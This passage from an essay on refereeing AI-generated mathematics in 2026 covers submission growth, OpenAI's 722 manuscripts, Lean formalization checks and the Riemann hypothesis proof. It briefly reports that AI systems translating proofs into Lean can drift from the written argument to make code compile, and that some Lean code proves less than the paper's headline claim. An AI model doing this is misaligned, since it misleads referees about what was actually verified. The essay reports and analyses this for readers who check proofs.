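Chapter 8, on Ehrhart's volume conjecture, is less settled. The conjecture limits the volume of a convex shape whose center of mass is its only interior point with whole-number coordinates. Neither of the two assessments found an error, but one recommended minor revisions and the other major ones. The stricter assessment found several analytic passages too compressed to verify. One relies on approximations that must hold uniformly, and another uses positivity arguments whose hypotheses need checking. The assessment gave no counterexample. Sienicki and Sienicki classify the chapter as "verification incomplete", with possible unresolved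 gaps.

At a journal, the referee would normally list the compressed passages and the author would expand them, which would usually show whether each was a harmless omission or a real problem. OpenAI had accepted responsibility for the proofs, so it could have been asked to do this, but Sienicki and Sienicki describe no exchange with OpenAI about these passages.

OpenAI's Lean proof of the result gives strong reason to believe the theorem if the formal statement matches the one in the manuscript, but it doesn't fill the gaps in the prose. Later research can also make a doubtful passage less important. Chapter 7 shows that it is hard to find even approximately the closest point to a given point in a lattice, a regular grid of points in *n* dimensions. Some of its calculations are abbreviated, but a later paper by Song improves the approximation factor from *n*^(1/400) to *n*^(1/8 − ε), where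 ε is any small positive number. If the two papers use matching definitions and assumptions, Song's theorem implies the weaker one, even if the original calculations are wrong. Chapter 8 has no such support, since a later paper by Liu determines which shapes reach the maximum volume but does not prove the limit itself.

The objection to Chapter 6 was simply wrong. The chapter is about quantum parallel repetition, which asks how likely players who share entangled particles are to win many copies of a game at once. Sienicki and Sienicki had earlier published an audit of this chapter, in which they thought they had found a reversed condition in a lemma. The condition in OpenAI's manuscript is

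(1 / (*n* − |*D*|)) Σ_{*i* ∉ *D*} P(W̅_*i* | W_*D*) > δ.

W_*D* means that the players win every copy in the set *D*, and W̅_*i*, with a bar over the W, means that they lose copy *i*. The condition is that, given wins on all the copies in *D*, the average chance of losing one of the remaining copies is greater than δ. The software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, which turned the chance of losing into the chance of winning. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula and could have supported a counterexample to it. The auditors withdrew the objection when they saw the bar in the typeset manuscript.

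An author who knew the proof would probably have noticed the missing bar immediately on reading the objection. A submitter who didn't understand the lemma might have passed the objection straight to the model. If the model had received the same damaged text, that text would have supported the objection, and the model might have "repaired" a lemma that was already correct. A model working from the original manuscript could well have found the mistake. Before asking for a revision, a submitter should at least compare the formula in the objection with the one on the typeset page, which doesn't require understanding the proof.

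## Referee time and the number of submissions

Refereeing a paper takes longer when the submitter can't answer the referee's questions. AI also increases the number of papers that need a report. In the past, the work of writing a paper limited submissions. Papers took far longer to write than to referee, so authors could easily do their share of the refereeing by reviewing a few papers for each one they submitted.

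Language models have largely removed this limit. The Birmingham mathematician David Craven can now press a button and get a respectable 20-page paper on a minor problem in his area, though he would have to read it to know whether it was correct. In *Where will all the papers go?*, Craven (2026) estimates that he could produce two papers a day and read them carefully enough that any remaining errors would be subtle. Over 200 working days, he would produce 400 papers. Refereeing them at eight to ten hours per report would take 3,200 to 4,000 hours, enough to occupy about two full-time referees.

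Some submitters still limit their output by checking it first. Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026), in *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, describe a system that searches arXiv papers for open problems and tries to solve them. They kept to Banach space theory, a branch of analysis, because somebody who knew the field had to verify the results. Many of the solutions the model presented as complete passed this check. A referee who receives one of these proofs is at least the second expert to read it, but if a submitter skips the check, the referee may be the first person to read the proof.

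### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on GitHub and claimed progress on 372 open problems. The company had given its model about 4,000 problems. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate the average computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, OpenAI spent between $1,100 and $11,000 for each problem on which it claimed progress, which is cheap for a problem that could take a mathematician years.

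One report on each manuscript, at eight to ten hours per report, would take about 5,800 to 7,200 hours, or between three and four years for a single referee working 1,800 hours a year. Some manuscripts would take much longer than average. One, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, runs to 199 pages. Another settles a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, the question of whether any algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions. It is only 62 pages long but depends on two other new results from the same release, so a referee would have to check those too or take them on trust. However, OpenAI said that 300 of the main results came with a Lean proof, which could save referees much of the work on those.

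Quick opinions would take far less time. At half an hour each, 722 would take 361 hours, or about nine working weeks. But they screen out only unimportant results, and OpenAI had chosen problems that people already wanted solved. Leech and colleagues count apparent proofs for 90 problems on an AI-ranked list of the 500 most important open ones. Experts could probably set aside some minor results this way, but many papers would still need a technical referee.

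*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that a sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts less than 24 hours after the release. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. A referee who received only one of those two could have followed every line and still approved a false proof.

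OpenAI attached an explanation of the flaw to each withdrawn paper and revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying what some results depended on. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company welcomed scrutiny, tried to correct errors promptly and withdrew papers it could not repair, according to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Leech and colleagues consider repairs like these normal in frontier mathematics.

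The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4 percent of the 722, but this figure covers only problems somebody had noticed within a few days. It is not an error rate, because nobody could have read all the manuscripts by then.

Checking the manuscripts fell to whoever cared about a particular problem. OpenAI did not send them to a journal as a batch, which would have added three or four years of work to an editor's queue. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), summarizing a report in The Verge, says that more than three dozen mathematicians described the release in words like overwhelming and surreal, and that other people were having to check the results. A group of professional mathematicians opposed to AI's influence on their field complained that nobody had asked OpenAI to do this work.

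### How fast submissions are growing

The steady increase in ordinary papers is a bigger problem for journals than OpenAI's release. According to Craven, arXiv received 4,040 mathematics papers in January 2026 and 6,307 in August, a rise of 56 percent. The difference of 2,267 papers is more than three times the size of OpenAI's release. If authors sent all of these extra papers to journals, refereeing them would take 18,000 to 23,000 hours, or a month of full-time work for 120 to 150 people.

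Two months are weak evidence of a trend, and monthly totals vary with the academic calendar. But Harlev (2026), in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, also finds that monthly submissions have almost doubled since 2025 in the most affected fields, such as combinatorics. He does not know how much of the growth comes from worthless papers and how much from good mathematicians working faster. He thinks the difference may not matter for a referee's workload.

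ArXiv's figures include papers that are never submitted to a journal. Craven expects the increase to reach journals a few weeks after it reaches arXiv, and doubts they can handle 50 percent more submissions. The London Mathematical Society's figure of 265 days from submission to acceptance predates this rise.

A moderate increase in submissions can cause long delays. Suppose a journal can get 100 papers refereed each month and receives 100 that need refereeing. If that number rises to 156, the backlog grows by 56 papers a month. After a year, 672 papers are waiting, which is nearly seven months of work, and the wait keeps getting longer even if submissions stay at 156 a month.

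Journals can't easily solve this by recruiting more referees. Craven points out that editors choose people they know or search for people who have published in the area. They will avoid anyone they think mass-produces papers with AI. If they don't recognize such a person, they may choose someone who lacks the expertise their publications suggest. So requests go to the same human experts, who will either take on too much or refuse more often. Many mathematicians referee because they want others to referee their own papers, and Craven thinks this exchange breaks down when much of the work comes from models that never referee in return.

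Companies may add less to this load than individuals do. As Craven says, OpenAI gains more from a press release than from a journal publication, whereas a new PhD needs publications to get a job. Dolores-Cuenca (2026), in *A new type of paper mill*, worries that a business could use AI to mass-produce correct papers and sell the authorship to mathematicians, but reports no actual case. Journals do not test whether submitters know what is in their papers.

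Competition also discourages authors from making their papers easy to referee. Harlev used AI to solve an open problem in queueing theory, then spent three weeks with his advisor refining the proof until the main idea was clear. Partway through, he began to worry that someone else would publish first. He could have avoided that risk by posting the first correct version, but it would have been harder to referee.

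### Rejecting papers that are probably wrong

An editor who can't find enough referees can send out fewer papers for review. To stop its backlog from growing, the journal in the example would have to reject 56 of the 156 papers without a technical report, on top of the ones it already rejects that way. One quick way to choose them is to judge whether each paper is likely to be correct from who submitted it and what it claims to prove.

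The journal that received Hiroki Fukui's magic-square paper did this, partly because its reviewer thought few number theorists would agree to search for the error. Fukui calls the refereeing of unsolicited claims about famous problems "a filter based on prior probability". He accepts that the reviewer was right to doubt his proof, but points out that the reviewer found nothing wrong with it.

This filter can save referees a lot of work. Suppose 1,000 unknown authors claim to have solved famous problems, and one claim in a hundred is correct. Refereeing them all would take 8,000 to 10,000 hours and find ten correct proofs, or 800 to 1,000 hours per correct proof. If half of the claims were correct, that figure would fall to 16 to 20 hours. Rejecting every claim unread is understandable when so few are correct, but it would be very wasteful if half were.

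Editors have to guess which case they are in, and their experience comes mostly from papers that people wrote without AI. Craven says his trust in AI-generated mathematics and his trust in human mathematics are converging. If models raise the share of correct claims from 1 percent to 20 percent, an editor who rejects all 1,000 papers loses 200 correct proofs instead of ten. The editor may not notice the change, since nobody reads the rejected papers. The share could also fall if people who can't judge a proof submit whatever a model gives them. An editor could estimate the share by sending a small random sample of the implausible papers to referees. In a sample of 50, the expected number of correct papers is ten if the share is 20 percent and 0.5 if it is 1 percent.

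An unknown author with a correct proof can't easily answer this kind of rejection, because it identifies no error. The author can try another journal, but its editor will probably reason the same way. In 2026, journals rejected some of Fukui's other papers because they were hard to read, out of scope or suspected of being written by AI. He concedes that some of the criticism was fair, but none of it involved checking the argument. Formalizing a proof is a way around the editor's doubts, though somebody still has to take an interest in the result. Dozens of people rebuilt the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day of its release. Fukui notes that the computer check would have given the same result for an unknown author, but that nobody can say whether so many people would have run it.

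A limit on how many papers each person may submit applies equally to unknown and established authors. Jones (2026) reports in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?* that arXiv recently decided to cap individual submissions, and Harlev mentions new quotas at a machine learning conference and a journal. A cap gives prolific submitters a reason to choose their best work, but it does not reduce submissions from thousands of people who each send one paper.

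### Whether mass-produced proofs exhaust attention

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, see AI-written proofs as a threat to more than journals. In 1979 the two computer scientists and their colleague Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process in which people read the proof, criticize it, generalize it and use it in their own work. This takes human attention, which is limited. DeMillo and Lipton now argue that AI has eliminated the effort of producing an argument, while reading one takes as much effort as ever. They conclude that if companies flood the literature with unexamined proofs, mathematicians will not have enough attention to find the valuable ones.

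DeMillo and Lipton exaggerate in places. Leech and colleagues estimate that the cost of a result is well above zero. DeMillo and Lipton also say that 162 of OpenAI's papers had Lean proofs, while OpenAI counted 300. But their argument only requires that producing a proof is much cheaper than reading it, and the refereeing figures support that.

More seriously, DeMillo and Lipton also insist that posting these papers on GitHub does not oblige mathematicians to read any of them. They challenge AI developers to pick one important result and present it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, which accepts all reasonable abstracts. The developer would have to send somebody who could explain the proof and answer questions, and would lose standing if the result turned out to be wrong. But if mathematicians can ignore the other 721 manuscripts, it is unclear how those manuscripts exhaust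 anyone's attention. DeMillo and Lipton expect that AI will produce a huge number of unread papers and that mathematics will carry on.

Some people can't easily ignore a claimed proof. A doctoral student working on one of the 372 problems has to decide whether to continue, and may need to understand a long manuscript to do so. DeMillo and Lipton cite a related warning from the mathematician Terence Tao that undigested machine solutions discourage people from looking for more illuminating ones. A wrong proof could have the same effect for as long as people believed it.

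### Checking proofs when somebody needs them

The opposing view is that an unread proof is almost no burden until somebody wants to use it. A reader who commented on Dolores-Cuenca's article imagined journals publishing a tiny share of research, with everything else in public repositories, where it would become clear over time which results were useful. Goldman (2026) goes further and answers no to the question in his title, *Do We Still Need Mathematical Journals?*

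Checking papers only when someone needs to use them could save a lot of time. Suppose 900 out of 1,000 papers are never used and the other 100 each have five users. Refereeing all 1,000 in advance at ten hours each takes 10,000 hours. If every user checks the paper they need, the total is 5,000 hours. If the first user of each paper publishes their check and the other four rely on it, the total falls to 1,000 hours. The largest saving therefore depends on a public record of who has checked what. Journals provide a rough version of that record by publishing refereed papers.

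This arrangement works only if people check a result before they build on it. Two of OpenAI's three withdrawn papers failed because of a construction from another manuscript. An AI system can write a series of papers that depend on one another before anybody reads the first. Whoever needs the last result then has to check every paper in the series, which may be far more work than refereeing one paper.

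AI can also save referees time. Craven describes a mathematician whose model finds an old paper containing nearly the lemma she needs, then finds a counterexample to one of her steps, saving her weeks of work on a false claim. A referee could use a model in the same way. Many authors already run their drafts through one before posting them. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) describes a sample of arXiv papers in which the share with a major error fell from 5.95 to 1.46 percent in August and September, though the later figure is only two papers out of 137.

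The average report takes eight to ten hours. To offset a 56 percent rise in submissions, AI would have to cut that to between five and six and a half hours. Craven thinks it reasonable to expect more than twice as many arXiv papers in January 2027 as a year earlier, and in that case a report could take no more than four or five hours. AI saves the most time when it finds a fatal mistake, because the referee can confirm the mistake and stop reading. When AI finds no mistakes, the referee still has to decide how much of the proof to read, and such cases will become more common as AI-written proofs improve.

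## Computer-checked proofs in place of trust in the author

If a computer has checked every step of a proof, the referee does not have to choose which steps to read for errors. Somebody first has to formalize the proof, which means rewriting it in a language such as Lean. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formalized proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

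Thomas Hales took up formalization when referees could not fully verify his best-known result, a proof of the Kepler conjecture. The conjecture says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. The proof, which he announced in 1998, consisted of some 250 pages and three gigabytes of computation. Fukui recounts that after years of work, the referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* reportedly said they were 99 percent certain the proof was correct but could not check all the computations. Hales had meanwhile started a project to formalize the whole proof. It took about 20 work-years and finished in 2014.

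### How a computer checks a proof

Formalization starts with a formal statement of the theorem. In Lean, Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes looks roughly like this:

∀ *n* : ℕ, ∃ *p* : ℕ, *p* > *n* ∧ Prime *p*

In words, for every natural number *n* there is a natural number *p* that is greater than *n* and prime. Every term, including "prime", needs a definition. Most definitions come from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, to which more than 700 people have contributed. According to Hales, it contains over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems. A new proof can use any of them.

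Next, a person or an AI system writes the formal proof. Each step must follow from the definitions, the axioms or earlier theorems by a fixed rule. The usual short proof of Euclid's theorem skips showing that the new prime is not on the original list, and Lean would not accept the proof until the writer supplied that step. A writer who wants to postpone a step can type "sorry" in its place, and Lean flags the proof as incomplete.

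Nobody writes out all the logic by hand. Lean has programs that fill in routine steps, and those programs may contain mistakes. But everything they produce goes to the kernel, a small core program that accepts or rejects the finished proof. A mistake by one of these programs or by a language model therefore normally leads to a rejection rather than a false theorem.

Finally, Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on, which are the statements it assumes without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms. Any others on the list are extra assumptions, and a leftover "sorry" appears there too. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's checklist for people who believe they have proved a theorem, includes this test and a check that Lean is compiling the file that contains the main theorem. A writer may legitimately add an axiom to assume an earlier result that is too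 hard to formalize. But Jason Rute warned on the Lean forum (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025) that each extra axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

### What the check settles for a referee

Fukui points out that an editor who sends out a paper is asking the referee several questions at once: whether the argument is free of gaps, whether the paper proves the theorem it claims to prove, whether the result matters, and whether other mathematicians can learn from it. A kernel check completely answers the question about gaps. It helps establish that the paper proves its claimed theorem, but only after somebody has confirmed that the formal statement has the same meaning as the theorem in the paper, which is called the statement match. It does not help judge whether the result is important or instructive.

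Once a proof passes a formal check, its author's record hardly matters. Suppose one claim in a hundred is correct, as with the famous problems that amateurs like to attempt, and a formal check misses one wrong proof in 10,000. (Both figures are invented.) Passing the check raises the odds that a claim is correct from 1 to 99 to about 100 to 1. Approval by a referee who catches half of the wrong papers would raise them only to 2 to 99.

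The check also works if the submitter doesn't understand the proof, and the referee has no gaps to ask about. But some trust remains. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral researcher in Montreal, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results verified in Lean, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He doesn't consider himself to know that a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself.

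Most people will take the computer's result on someone else's word, as mathematicians already do when they cite a theorem from a journal without reading its proof. But anyone with a large enough computer can repeat a kernel check, while nobody can repeat a referee's reading of a proof. The Lean reference manual specifies what a user of the basic check still has to trust, including that the formal statement means what it is supposed to mean and that whoever wrote the imported libraries was honest.

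### Buzzard's four questions

Around 45 percent of the 722 papers that OpenAI posted in October 2026 came with some Lean code. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, explains how to interpret such code in a post on his blog, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He gives four questions to ask, especially if an AI wrote the code:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper?
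2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

To show how a statement can go wrong, Buzzard gives an attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem:

∀ *a b c n* : ℕ, *n* ≥ 3 → *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* ≠ *c*^*n*

This line is false because 0 is a natural number in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. But it looks right, and Lean accepts it as well-formed.

This mistake would do little harm, because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too weak is more dangerous. If the writer had accidentally required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would meet the condition, so the statement would automatically be true and Lean would accept a very short proof of it. A kernel check therefore offers no protection against a formal statement that claims too little, though it offers some against one that claims too much.

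Some of OpenAI's Lean code proves less than the accompanying paper. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had described the code only as going with the paper, but a reader who saw that a paper "came with Lean" could easily have assumed that the code proved the main theorem.

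An expert can usually compare a short statement with the paper in a few minutes, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof no single person fully understands. About 5,600 lines of AI-written code define the terms in its statement, including the exceptional groups on the list. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is good evidence that no real group was left off the list, since the theorem would then be false, but weaker evidence that no definition is so broad that it lets in groups that don't belong.

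Compiling the code can require a very large computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory while compiling it. He told the company he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Code that compiles may still not prove the advertised statement, for instance if it redefines a familiar term to make the theorem easier to prove. A program called Comparator tests for this by comparing the theorem the code proves with a separate copy of the intended statement. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that Buzzard also recommends running Comparator in a stricter mode to guard against kernel bugs. Nobody had yet run all these tests on many of OpenAI's papers, though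 Buzzard saw no reason to think any would fail.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Eight days after Buzzard's post, mathematicians had to answer all four questions about the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in their subject. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which begins as the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + … and extends to complex numbers *s*. The distribution of the primes depends on where this function equals zero. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

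On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's language model. It consisted of 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines of Lean, accompanied only by a four-page note that did not contain the argument. According to Fukui, Alpöge explained that he had not yet mastered the large body of mathematics around the proof and thought it wrong to post an enormous unreadable document. His note put the written version at over 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called that figure a joke and that the real length was 60,000 pages.

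Alpöge did contribute mathematics. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes parts of the note in which he describes finding the combination of ideas to pursue and steering the work to the right setting. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A referee who got stuck deep in the argument could not have counted on him to explain it, and no referee could have read 60,000 pages.

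Mathematicians could check the proof without his help, partly because Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added it. In ordinary language, the statement is that if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

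The statement excludes *s* = 1 because of a problem that experts noticed years before the proof. The zeta function has no value there, but a function in Lean needs a value everywhere, so Mathlib gives it one. Buzzard and another number theorist, Jordan Ellenberg, realized that an early version of the statement depended on this value, which nobody had chosen deliberately. If it had been zero, the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll showed that it was about −0.98, but the current statement leaves out *s* = 1 anyway. Fukui calls the people who did this work the effective referees of Alpöge's theorem.

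Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all the files on the day of the release. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports no errors and no axioms beyond the three standard ones. He also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files in his build were identical to the official copies, so nobody had altered a definition in them. One independently written kernel accepted the proof in 28 minutes and another in just over three minutes. A few older checkers neither accepted nor rejected it, because they lacked a feature needed to process it or used a different version of Lean.

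The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities published *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement expressing "full confidence" in the proof. It goes through Buzzard's four questions in order. By then volunteers had put Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis into a separate file, and two independent tools had confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement. Several kernels had also accepted an exported copy of the proof, which contained no executable code that could have interfered with them.

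Sutherland also gave people who distrust the definition of the zeta function another way to check the statement. As Fukui describes, he used separately formalized results to derive equivalent facts about whole numbers from the theorem. One of these, due to Jeffrey Lagarias, is that for every *n* ≥ 1,

σ(*n*) ≤ *H*_*n* + e^(*H*_*n*) ln *H*_*n*.

Here σ(*n*) is the sum of the divisors of *n*, and *H*_*n* is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*. For *n* = 6 the left side is 12 and the right side is about 12.8. A reader can understand this inequality without knowing what a zero of the zeta function is.

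Fukui contrasts the case with Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the *abc* conjecture, also in number theory. In 2018, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported that the proof had a gap that no small change could repair. Mochizuki disagreed, and in 2021 his own institute's journal published the proof after a committee that excluded him approved it. Most mathematicians still do not accept it. Nobody has formalized Mochizuki's argument, so the two proofs did not face the same test. Still, a check that anyone could repeat settled the correctness of the other proof in a day, while the dispute over Mochizuki's continued after the journal approved it.

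### The magic-square paper

A formalization that fails can also be useful. Hiroki Fukui argued in a sixty-page manuscript that nine different square numbers can never form a three-by-three magic square, in which every row, column and diagonal has the same sum. A journal's reviewer suggested that he write the proof in Lean, a language he had never used. He spent months on it, with AI coding agents doing most of the typing.

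The argument used induction, which means proving the simplest cases and then showing that each further case follows from earlier ones. Fukui sorted the cases by *k*, the number of different primes that divide the entries and leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Lean accepted his proof for *k* up to 2, but he could not complete the step to larger *k*.

For that step, he needed certain polynomials never to take square values. The manuscript had argued only that they were not squares as polynomials, which is a weaker claim. For example, *t*² + 1 is not the square of any polynomial. If it were, it would equal

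(*at* + *b*)² = *a*²*t*² + 2*abt* + *b*²,

so *a*² and *b*² would both be 1 while 2*ab* was 0, which is impossible. But at *t* = 0 the value of *t*² + 1 is 1, which is a square. At *t* = 3/4 it is 25/16, the square of 5/4. A polynomial that is not a square can therefore still take square values, and each such value is a case that the argument has not ruled out.

This kind of error is easy to miss in prose. A sentence like "the discriminant is not a square" is true in one sense, but a reader may accept it in the other. In Lean the two senses are different statements, and a proof of one does not count as a proof of the other.

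Fukui had to write the claim he needed as an explicit hypothesis, and Lean then accepted a proof that the theorem follows from it. He realized that his sixty pages contained no proof of the claim only when he saw it on its own. Lean had not pointed to the error the way a referee might have. The claim may still be true, and anyone who wants to judge the argument can now start there instead of on page one.

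Acceptance by the kernel shows that the formal statement has a proof, but a failed attempt may mean either that the argument has a gap or that the person has not found the right way to express it in Lean. Fukui had to work out which it was. In a human-written paper, a referee would probably have raised this with the author. Here the submitter found the gap before any number theorist had spent days on the paper.

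### Statements written by the submitter

Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis was trustworthy because experts had written and corrected it before Alpöge had a proof. Most new theorems have no existing statement of this kind, so the submitter or the submitter's AI writes one. Fukui argues that statements written this way deserve more scrutiny. One partial solution is a public collection of open problems already stated in Lean, such as Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures, which includes the magic-square problem. But this works only for problems that somebody has already thought of.

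Alpöge's release also proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about relatives of the zeta function called Dirichlet L-functions. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains that the release itself supplied the three statements about these functions, and tests what would happen if someone changed them. Two of them contain a strict inequality that correctly leaves out genuine zeros with real part 0, since the hypothesis concerns only zeros with real part strictly between 0 and 1. If the inequality had been "at least 0" instead of "greater than 0", the statements would have been false and unprovable. If the statements had excluded too many zeros, the kernel would have accepted a weaker theorem.

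### The written proof beside the formal one

Even a Lean proof of the right statement need not follow the written proof beside it. In September 2026, OpenAI released a written proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion can break down, along with an AI translation into Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) conclude in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. An AI system trying to produce code that compiles can depart from the original argument whenever this makes the task easier.

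Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose, which faithful translation requires, is in general harder than the halting problem. The halting problem is to determine whether a given computer program will ever stop, and no algorithm can solve it for every program. But the theorem applies to a method that must work on every possible text. People regularly resolve the ambiguities in particular papers, though this is harder when there is no author to ask.

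If a journal's readers only want to use the theorem, they can rely on the formal proof and ignore flaws in the text. If they want to learn the method, the written argument must also be right, and a referee still has to read it. The compressed passages that auditors found in OpenAI's ten August results are a problem for readers who want to learn the method.

### Cost and checker bugs

Until recently, formalizing a research paper was too much work for most authors. Hales's proof took 20 work-years and ran to about 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Claude produced Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Line counts exaggerate the improvement, since AI systems write very long proofs. Another company, Math Inc., cut its formal proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions from about 500,000 lines to 200,000. Within five days of Alpöge's release, others had produced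 a version of his proof about 150 times shorter. Still, Hales considers formalization by AI a practical reality, and a journal that required formal proofs in 2026 would be asking much less of authors than in 2020.

Formalization now takes the most work where Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions. According to Xena, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib before anybody can begin to prove it. AI can write those lines quickly, but an expert still has to read them to confirm that the formal statement matches the original. In such fields, formalizing a paper could easily create more reading for the referee than it saves.

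Kernels can also have bugs. In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, attributes this to a programming error, not a flaw in Lean's underlying logic, in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). His team had a fix ready an hour after the report. An outdated version of an independent checker had also accepted the false proof, because of an unrelated bug. Two checkers with different bugs therefore provide less protection than they seem to if an AI system can keep searching for a false proof that both accept.

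*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean's developers responded by adding four more kernels. One of them has a formal proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, provided ordinary set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both that kernel and the proof under close human supervision, and the official kernel checked the proof. This is slightly circular, and the software that compiles the kernel could have faults, so the developers also made a version in another programming language. For the Riemann hypothesis, a bug would have had to get past all of these kernels and several third-party checkers. A referee of an ordinary paper with Lean code has much more reason to worry about whether the Lean statement matches the paper's theorem than about a kernel bug.

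### Formal correctness and understanding

Some philosophers and mathematicians deny that a proof is good just because its statement matches and every kernel accepts it. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) argue in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have epistemic value, by which they mean that it suits the purposes for which mathematicians use proofs.

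In 1999 the mathematician Yehuda Rav argued that mathematics needs more than knowing which statements are true. He imagined an oracle that could determine whether any mathematical statement was true, and thought it would ruin mathematics, because people invent new methods and concepts while they look for proofs. A 17-million-line proof that nobody has read is close to such an oracle. Conversely, Weatherall and Wolfson say that some incorrect proofs have turned out to be exceptionally valuable. The flawed AI draft in which Marc Lackenby found a clever strategy for his problem about finite groups would be a modest example.

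They also reverse the usual account of how informal and formal proofs are related. Logicians designed formal systems to capture arguments that mathematicians already accepted, so it is no surprise that good proofs can usually be formalized. On this view, being formalizable is not what makes them good.

The philosopher and logician Jeremy Avigad defends what Weatherall and Wolfson call the Standard View, which they attack. In his account, an informal statement is a theorem exactly when its formal counterpart has a formal proof, and to judge a proof correct is in effect to judge that such a formal proof exists. He does not deny that proofs also serve other purposes, and he thinks the qualities that make a proof illuminating can also help people see that it is correct. Weatherall and Wolfson accept that some versions of the Standard View are compatible with their own view, but object that those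 versions explain little about how mathematics works.

An incorrect proof can contain a wonderful idea, but correctness is still necessary for a journal, because publishing a theorem tells readers that they can rely on it. Lackenby's draft became a theorem only after he had explained how to fill the gap. The claim that correctness is not sufficient is harder to answer, and it means that a referee still has something to judge after the kernel has accepted a proof.

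A correct proof can be useful before anyone understands it, as the Riemann hypothesis shows. Mathematicians had proved many theorems by assuming the hypothesis or its generalization, and those theorems no longer need the assumption. One of them is about the Miller–Rabin test for primes, which normally uses random values and so has a small chance of error. The generalized hypothesis implies that any number *n* that is not prime fails the test for some value up to 2(ln *n*)². Passing the test for all of those values therefore now proves that *n* is prime, and a 100-digit number requires at most about 106,000 of them.

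DeMillo and Lipton, who think that belief in a theorem comes from a social process, call mass-produced proofs "dead logical artifacts" in a preprint dated two days before Alpöge's release. Experts believed the theorem in that release within a day, before anybody had absorbed the proof. But nobody can yet apply the proof's method to another problem with much confidence, and that does require people to read and explain it.

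That work has started. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page guide written with three AI systems, deduces the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen hypotheses stated in classical terms, but proves none of the thirteen outright. According to Fukui, the page for the shortened Lean proof says that "no mathematician has read it through". On November 24, three mathematicians proposed a public collaboration whose goals include a proof that people can read.

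## AI systems as proof checkers

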